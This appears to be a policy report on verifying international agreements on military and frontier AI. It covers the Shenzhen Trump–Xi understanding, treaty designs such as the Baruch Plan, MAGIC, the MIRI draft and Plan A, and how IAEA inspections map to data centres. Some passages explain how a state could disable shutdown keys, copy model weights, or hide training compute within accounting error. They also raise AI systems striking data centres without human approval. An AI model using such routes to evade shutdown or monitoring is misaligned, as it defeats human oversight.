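Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that they had reached an understanding on military AI.

Bessent gave more than one version of what Trump and Xi agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This last version is narrower than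 the first because it covers only the start of a large operation, not every decision.

China's account is vaguer still. The state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) says Xi called for the two countries to cooperate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The accounts are compatible, since human control of AI would include human control of weapons, but the Chinese one commits Beijing to much less.

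No joint text has settled the difference. The only declaration from Shenzhen in both leaders' names is a joint statement with Vladimir Putin, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) called the agreements modest. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

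On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) by Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead. "Globalist" would single out international bodies, while "robust" would cover strict domestic laws too. On either reading, Trump was not offering to put American AI under an outside authority. He did concede that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call for human control, but Xi did not offer inspections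 either.

The three questions for a checkable rule show how much work the understanding would need. In a hypothetical case, an army uses 300 drones to attack a port. An officer approves the operation at dawn, and for the next six hours software chooses which ships and cranes to hit.

Like any rule on human involvement, this one would be hard to check, because the strikes look the same from outside whether a person or a machine approved them. If the army hacked the port's computers instead, the victim might not even realise at first that it had been attacked. An inspector would need the army's records and software, which no army is likely to show a rival in peacetime, let alone during the war, when the question would arise.

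Even with perfect access, inspectors could not tell whether the attack broke the rule. It satisfies Bessent's last wording because a human launched it, but it probably violates his first because the software made hundreds of military decisions alone. The first wording, however, seems to forbid the automatic guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles. These guns can fire without a person approving each shot because there is no time to ask. Navies will not give them up, so the two leaders presumably meant something closer to "major" operations, but they have not defined "major" or "involved".

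Neither country has accepted a check on its own armed forces, but the understanding may still be useful. It gives each government a promise to cite when the other's forces appear to break it, and gives officials a starting point for a written text. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he defended new limits on China's access to American chips and said that US companies needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

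### Wider talks on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main diplomatic meetings devoted to military AI as a whole. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, hosted by South Korea in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". Support fell at the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China both declined. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They are voluntary, and states share information about their national oversight only where their security allows. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants responsible limits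 but none wants to accept them before its rivals do.

The United States sponsored a similar Political Declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states endorsed. China did not endorse it, so this document too leaves out one of the two countries whose rivalry matters most.

The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could in principle lead to binding law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023, they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and to report by the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group worked on a two-part approach that would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

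The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and would take effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. No protocol on autonomous weapons is therefore in force in December 2026. The convention has no inspectorate, so a protocol modelled on the existing ones would not solve the Shenzhen problem of checking human involvement.

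### Civilian bodies

The UN's newest AI bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025, are confined to the non-military domain. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits but cannot demand data from a company or recommend sanctions against a state. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

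Government testing institutes cooperate more closely. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched an international network in November 2024 and renamed it a year later to stress measurement and evaluation. China is not a member. In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts tested one of Meta's open-weight models with the same kinds of questions. Small differences in method affected the scores, so the institutes have since worked on common procedures. A later exercise tested AI agents for cybersecurity risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

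This is useful for any treaty that refers to test results, because two inspectorates that measure differently would dispute each other's findings. But the network has no right to enter laboratories and no authority over model releases. American participation also depends on CAISI. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly ordered CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations.

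Two European arrangements have legal force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national defence. The European Union's AI Act applies in 27 countries and comes closest to shared oversight. Developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must notify the European Commission once a model's training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a level that the example run of 10,000 chips in the previous section would pass. They must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the Commission from August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

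China has proposed a wider body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025 and presented it as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries better access to AI. He did not propose inspections of military systems. After Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States looks unlikely to join.

The table compares these arrangements.

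| Arrangement | What states share | Who checks | Military AI covered? | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | A promise of human control over nuclear use | Nobody | Yes, nuclear decisions only | Nothing specified |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Views on risks; testing methods expected | Nobody | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Alerts about serious incidents | Nobody; the sender decides what to report | Not specified | Follow-up undefined |
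| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | A promise of human involvement, on the American account | Nobody | Yes, but the scope is unclear | Nothing specified |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | Voluntary information on national oversight | Each state checks itself | Yes | Diplomatic criticism |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Views and draft rules | Nobody | Yes, autonomous weapons | No protocol in force to breach |
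| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Research summaries and policy views | Nobody; the panel only assesses research | No | No state obligations to breach |
| Network of testing institutes | Test methods and some results | Institutes test models, with developers' consent where needed | No | No penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | Reports on how parties apply it | A conference of the parties | No, it leaves out national defence | Discussion among the parties |
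| EU AI Act | Developers' notices, documents and incident reports | European Commission | No | Fines and limits on sale |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | Rules, expertise and access to AI | No inspections proposed | Not in the proposal | Nothing specified |

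## Choosing who holds authority: inspection, certification or joint ownership

None of the agreements between Washington and Beijing gives either government authority over the other's AI. Proposals for such authority differ on who could inspect AI systems, forbid them or switch them off. The most ambitious proposal, common ownership of the dangerous technology, is also the oldest. The United States offered it for atomic energy less than a year after Hiroshima.

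### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior US State Department official, began to study how the world could control atomic energy. A panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, did most of the work, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplying much of the reasoning. Their conclusions, published that March, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

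The consultants rejected a ban policed by inspectors. If governments kept their own enrichment plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs, and inspectors would have to guess the intentions of engineers who knew the plants better than they did. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted only of policing.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run everything dangerous, including uranium mines and the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. States could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to establish its purpose, because no state could lawfully have one. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, the seizure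 would openly warn the other countries, which would still have plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

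Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused any change to the veto.

Each side had good reason to fear the other's sequence. The American sequence would have let foreign surveyors map Soviet uranium and industry while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet one, Washington would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Moscow was building some. Moscow also wanted to keep its veto because most UN members then sided with Washington, and it expected to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules. Baruch argued that penalties would be worthless if the guilty party could veto them.

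The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A softer line on the veto probably could not have saved the plan, though historians still argue about this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way.

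The same dispute over sequence would be worse in an AI agreement, because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. A demand that the leading state disarm first would be almost impossible to satisfy.

### A single laboratory for the world, or for allies

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) applied joint ownership to AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. Member states would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere in the world except at a highly secure consortium, which would share the benefits among them. Companies could still build narrow models for particular tasks. The paper does not address whether states would agree to this or what laws would enforce the ban.

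A joint laboratory would still need inspectors. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, discusses two similar ideas, the investor Ian Hogarth's "island" for superintelligence research and a "CERN for AI" favoured by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He notes that either would require states to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere.

If the ban held, a consortium would make covert military use much harder, since no state would have a frontier cluster of its own to divert. It would also make it harder for terrorists and criminals to steal model weights, because there would be one well-guarded set instead of sets held by a dozen companies. Its effect on open military use would depend on its members, who could agree to have it design weapons for them all.

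The main danger is that the host country will seize the laboratory. Spreading the sites among several countries, as Lilienthal's panel suggested for enrichment plants, would help less with AI. Seizing one of ten enrichment plants gives a government only a tenth of the output, but a single data centre may hold a complete copy of the model.

The research organisation Forethought suggested a more commercial precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international body that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual comparisons with CERN and the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

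Intelsat began in 1964, and its members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, started with about 61% of the votes. It could block any important decision but needed some support from partners to pass one. The United States quickly got a working system and kept most of the control, while its partners got a share of the business and a growing say in decisions.

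The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An Intelsat for AI would probably also fail to include America's main rival, China. It could reassure America's allies that Washington was not secretly turning a shared model into a weapon, since their own staff would work on it. But China would know no more about American AI than before, and might have a stronger rival to fear.

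### An inspectorate without the power to punish

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have proposed an "IAEA for AI". In most versions, developers keep their model weights while an international agency sets safety standards and inspects for compliance. Some would have the agency track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil adds a less familiar function, based on the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information in a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help.

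Such an agency is aimed at covert military use, and its standards could also make companies guard their models better against theft. It would not restrict open military use unless the parties agreed on a rule against it.

Wasil supports verification but doubts that inspectors' findings would lead to action. He looks at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2021, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked anything stricter. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but according to Wasil, the OPCW opened no official investigation.

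Gromyko in effect won his dispute with Baruch over the veto, and this would severely limit an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. China and the United States are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto any attempt to punish it.

Wasil concludes that compliance will vary with politics, and that countries should use whatever time an agreement gives them. Researchers at a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build advanced AI safely before the arrangement broke down. This makes sense if the danger is an AI system that escapes control, which research might solve, but less sense for deliberate weaponisation, which would remain just as tempting over time.

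### Certification backed by trade

Countries could punish a breach without the Security Council by restricting trade with the offender. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to sell it chips and other inputs.

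Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and a government can keep out airlines from a country whose supervision is poor. Under the AI scheme, companies would hold their own weights, national regulators would inspect the companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators. Foreign inspectors would therefore see far less of any one model. No state could block a finding that its own supervision was inadequate, but a state with a large enough economy could withstand one, because few governments would ban imports from the United States or China.

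The trade ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer inspecting imported machine parts can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design them. Banning exports of the chips looks more practical, since few companies make them.

The scheme would mainly help prevent weaponisation by non-state actors, because a government that wanted its companies to keep their foreign customers would have to make those companies test their models and protect the weights. It covers only civilian AI, as its title indicates, so it would not restrict what an army used, and a certified regulator might never inspect a data centre doing secret military work.

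### Two rivals in charge

Other designers put the United States and China in charge because no agreement could bind those two governments against their will. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their main fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction.

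An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, and either Council member could veto its decisions. The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site |
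| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission. It would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep running models they had already trained, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

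To enforce these limits, the draft centralises chips by requiring each party to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit of 16 follows from the earlier formula for training compute. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so at 50% utilisation an undeclared cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

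Centralised chips could remain privately owned. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. It could instead accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA and the United States.

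The draft relies on national verification more than on a neutral inspectorate. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, whose intelligence agencies would draw their own conclusions. This avoids the problem of a government refusing to trust an international agency's verdict.

The veto is still a weak point. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the inspection takes place only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. If China suspected the United States of hiding a data centre, the United States could therefore block the inspection, and China could likewise block inspections of its own sites. A refusal would strongly suggest guilt but would not prove it.

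Deadlock would also keep old limits in place. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. As algorithms improved, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce more capable models, and either government could block a lasting reduction in the limit. Scher and colleagues try to slow this growth in capability by also restricting research into better algorithms and chips.

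The draft is designed to prevent superintelligence, so its effect on weaponisation is uneven. It would stop a state from training a much stronger model for military use, openly or covertly. It would still allow armies to use the models they already had, and it would barely affect small drone-guidance models. It also could not recall the open-weight models that terrorists can already download.

### Each state regulates its own companies

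The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more permissive design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes an imagined future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, his team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like the plan will happen (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

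Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what those companies do, with no global regulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would go on training models and selling access to them. But they would work in licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter, and under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. The two governments would also jointly control where new chips went.

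Companies would have to publish their research methods but would keep their weights. From 2030, neither country would let large companies train new open-weight models. That would make it harder for terrorists to get newer models, although older ones would stay in circulation. Publishing the methods, however, would help anyone with a hidden cluster.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan provides no way to settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi gives way. The critique argues that states sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by raw power, and compares Plan A unfavourably with the World Trade Organization's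 procedures.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but still thought that transparency with improvised bargaining would be better than the current situation. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, when the two governments cooperated closely while spying on each other. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those governments were fighting a common enemy.

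The critique also gives a reason for the gap that would apply to almost any design. If only two states vote, they can deadlock, and if others get a casting vote, one of the two will fear being outvoted. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues allows deadlock, while under Plan A the result depends on bargaining strength.

Supporters call Plan A "trustless", meaning that neither side can gain by cheating. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever judged the evidence. He adds that although monitoring can detect violations, it cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or the balance of power have changed.

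A looser alternative is for the United States and China to regulate in parallel, without a joint rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important safety decisions to be made within each country, because each government sees them as vital to its own security. Talks between the two would improve safety practices and let each learn about the other's. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view and now thinks the United States should regulate first, then invite China to match it. Parallel regulation could reduce accidents and theft, but it would do little to prevent deliberate weaponisation, which a government might also see as vital to its security.

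### Keys held by a rival

Plan A is more radical in how it enforces decisions than in how it makes them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data-centre chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either China or the United States stop them at any time. A country's chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from its rival.

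The parties would also build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side could then destroy the other's without bloodshed or a world war. The aim is to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the chips they had added since signing and return to roughly the old balance.

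Keys to the chips would let a party stop a violation without anyone else's consent, which no inspectorate can do. They would work against both open and covert military use, provided that the computing runs on chips with keys. Armed forces would be very reluctant to run their systems on such chips, since the enemy could switch them off at the start of a war. Keys would also be useless against a terrorist running a copied model on ordinary hardware.

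Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but identifies three ways in which the keys could fail. One is slow detection. The plan lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes AI about five times faster at improving itself, if allowed to. A violation would therefore unfold about 25 times faster in 2033 than before the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that once took a year might take less than a day in 2040, so inspectors who needed several days to detect a violation would be too late.

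The cheating state could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, copy its model weights elsewhere, and send troops to defend its data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States, which would then have to rely on China to destroy them.

Forethought worries most that the victim would decide not to act. Using the keys would lead the other side to use its own, and both countries would lose much of their economies. The victim could also end up weaker relative to its rival. Under the plan, China has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but each country also stores older chips out of the other's reach, in roughly the old proportions. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would have about a tenth as much compute left as the United States.

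Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start a major military strike that nobody could stop.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that, even if nobody cheated, a state whose economy depended less on AI chips would use its key simply to hurt a rival that depended on them more. Evidence of a forbidden AI project might also be only a disputed opinion from a panel of experts, unlike a missile launch, which radar can confirm.

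The designs divide authority as follows.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who inspects | Who can block action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World consortium | The consortium | Member states, to find outside projects | Depends on the voting rules |
| Intelsat-style venture | The venture | The partners, from inside | The largest investor |
| IAEA for AI | Developers | International staff | Any permanent member of the Security Council, over penalties |
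| Certification | Developers | National regulators, under international audit | Large importers, by ignoring the trade ban |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Developers; the technical body can request copies of monitored models | American and Chinese inspectors and the technical body | The United States or China |
| Plan A with shared keys | Developers | National regulators and the rival's auditors | No formal rule; either key holder can halt the chips |

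### What other countries would get

Most states have no frontier AI to give up. Designers of oversight agreements offer them a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they get access to the technology in return for restraint. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, parties may own AI chips under monitoring, while states outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them. Those states could still rent computing power in member countries, but members could cut off their access.

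The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment. Selling it to another party would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear technology. There is a separate dispute over whether sharing nuclear technology slowed or helped the spread of weapons.

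Plan A offers other countries more material rewards. They would host data centres, use the models and receive a share of the wealth the models created. Their political role would be small, and Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

One objection is that the bargain would keep today's leading countries ahead permanently. Under the draft treaty, the Council could amend the text by consensus, while other parties could only make recommendations. A Japanese university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need American and Chinese approval. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that countries such as Japan and those in Europe already risk falling irretrievably behind. A treaty with a low limit on training compute could legally prevent them from catching up.

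These countries might prefer to build their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", meaning capable states outside the two leaders, pool their data, computing infrastructure and research to reach the frontier. Their project would break the draft treaty's limits, so countries would have to choose between the two proposals.

Scher and colleagues reply that the Council could expand to include states with particular influence over AI. The Netherlands, for example, could demand a seat before agreeing to restrict sales by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with no such industry would have to accept the terms or go without. Plan A forecasts that power will spread more widely in time, with about ten companies in three to six countries each having at least a quarter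 of the leading company's compute by 2035. This assumes that the leaders will keep sharing after they have the power to stop.

### Who controls the overseer

An overseer that could stop a great power from weaponising AI would itself be very powerful. It would know where the chips were, what they were running and perhaps who was querying the models. The IAEA's power is much less of a worry, because it can neither seize a reactor nor switch one off.

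AI would also be more useful than nuclear weapons for seizing power at home. Kokotajlo points out that a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but might be able to use a superintelligent system to do it. He treats this as a reason for oversight, but it is equally a reason to worry about who would run the oversight.

The most specific complaint in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that governments could read data centre traffic through the optical taps required by Plan A. The plan limits this surveillance by letting some services delete users' conversations, but it caps fully private computing capacity at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a tiny share of the total expected under the plan. According to the critique, most business, engineering and political work will pass through the tapped data centres. The critique also notes that the plan has elaborate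 measures to stop a state from leaving the agreement but no comparable measure to stop one from ignoring the privacy rules.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the chip rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice nothing. This fairly answers the fear that officials would license laptops, but not the complaint about taps, because pharmacy inspections don't involve reading patients' private communications. One of the plan's authors took that complaint more seriously, and said the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on new open-weight models.

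Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse central data centres, monitored training and lists of AI researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of one to ten people. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology would weigh the same intrusive powers against a much smaller danger.

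The designs also shift power between states. Forethought fears that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in chips and algorithms, so that if the deal failed, China might win the resulting race and its leader might come to rule the world. Chinese officials could fear the same of the United States under an arrangement that preserved the American lead.

Sharing authority between rivals gives some protection, because neither can easily use the system for conquest while the other is watching, but it protects their citizens less. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical alternative that leaves power with the governments in charge, and that those governments would prefer the alternative. Even if Washington and Beijing completely distrusted each other, both might want to read what their own citizens ask an AI system, and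 neither would then have much reason to report the other for doing so.

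## Checking declared data centres

Under any of these designs, inspectors would start with the data centres each party has declared and leave the search for hidden ones to other methods. The IAEA has checked declared nuclear sites since the 1960s, and its procedure shows which parts of checking data centres are routine and which would be new.

### How nuclear inspectors check a site

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state declares a new nuclear plant to the agency as soon as it decides to build one, then supplies the layout, the expected flow of material and the accounting methods. Inspectors visit the finished plant to confirm that it matches the plans. The state also lists its nuclear material and reports every later change.

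The agency then keeps an account for each plant, or for each part of a large one. From time to time the operator measures everything on hand and compares it with the records:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a store of fuel assemblies, which staff can count, but it rarely is in a plant that handles powder or liquid, because no measurement is exact. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the extraction plant handles 800 kg of plutonium in a period, 1% is 8 kg, which may be enough for a bomb.

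Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's accounts with the material there. They read the records, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. A routine visit gives them access only to agreed points. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but they may make some visits without warning. At fuel factories, the operator may send figures every day to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare them with the material present. Every day's entry has to be right because the operator has already submitted the figures and cannot predict the visit.

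Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. Some seals have a loop of optical fibre and log each opening electronically. Inspectors have less need to measure the contents again if the seal is intact. Seals can also break by accident, so when inspectors find a broken one, they must measure the contents to find out whether anything is missing. Kelly (2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*) reported that the IAEA's first task on returning to Iran would be to check its seals and look for missing material.

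In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported that its work covered more than 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the 2025 verifications by the 2024 sites gives a little over two verifications per site.

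The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state once a year. The stronger conclusion is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use, while the weaker one covers only declared material. A state can receive the stronger conclusion only if it has accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in 2024, 75 received the stronger conclusion and 61 the weaker one, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A later EU statement to the IAEA's board also gave 75 as the number of states with the stronger conclusion, with 63 still under evaluation. In 2025, the IAEA announced that it could no longer draw any conclusion for states that keep an outdated agreement on small quantities of material.

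### The same steps in a data centre

Each step has a counterpart for AI.

| Step | At a nuclear plant | At a data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Layout, stock and flow of material | Location, power supply, network layout, serial number of every AI chip, log of large computing jobs |
| Accounting | Measured stock against recorded stock | Chips present against chips listed; computing time available against time declared |
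| Inspection | Counting, weighing and laboratory samples | Counting and testing chips, re-running parts of declared jobs |
| Seals and cameras | Signs that someone opened a container or moved fuel | Signs that someone opened a server, moved chips or changed the wiring |
| Yearly conclusion | All material, declared material only, or no conclusion | Whether declared computing kept to the rule, with a separate finding on hidden sites |

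Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium, because chips are separate items and the number in the racks should exactly match the number on the list. Sealing chips is harder than sealing used fuel, because a fuel container can stay shut for decades but technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. Inspectors would see many broken seals with innocent explanations, and would need a record of every repair.

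The bigger difference is that an operator can break the rule without moving any chips. Inspectors under a treaty would therefore also have to account for computing time, and their figures would be as inexact as those for a nuclear plant that handles powder. Suppose 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed for a year. Together they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 1%, they could overlook 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's notification threshold.

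Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, made the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an equivalent of each in both model development and compute. She then considered how complex each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She took no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

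She examines three of the tools closely and rates them as follows.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of public information about nuclear programmes | Public database of model releases, research, patents, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what the law requires | Developers publish more about compute use, misuse, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards | Medium |
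| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

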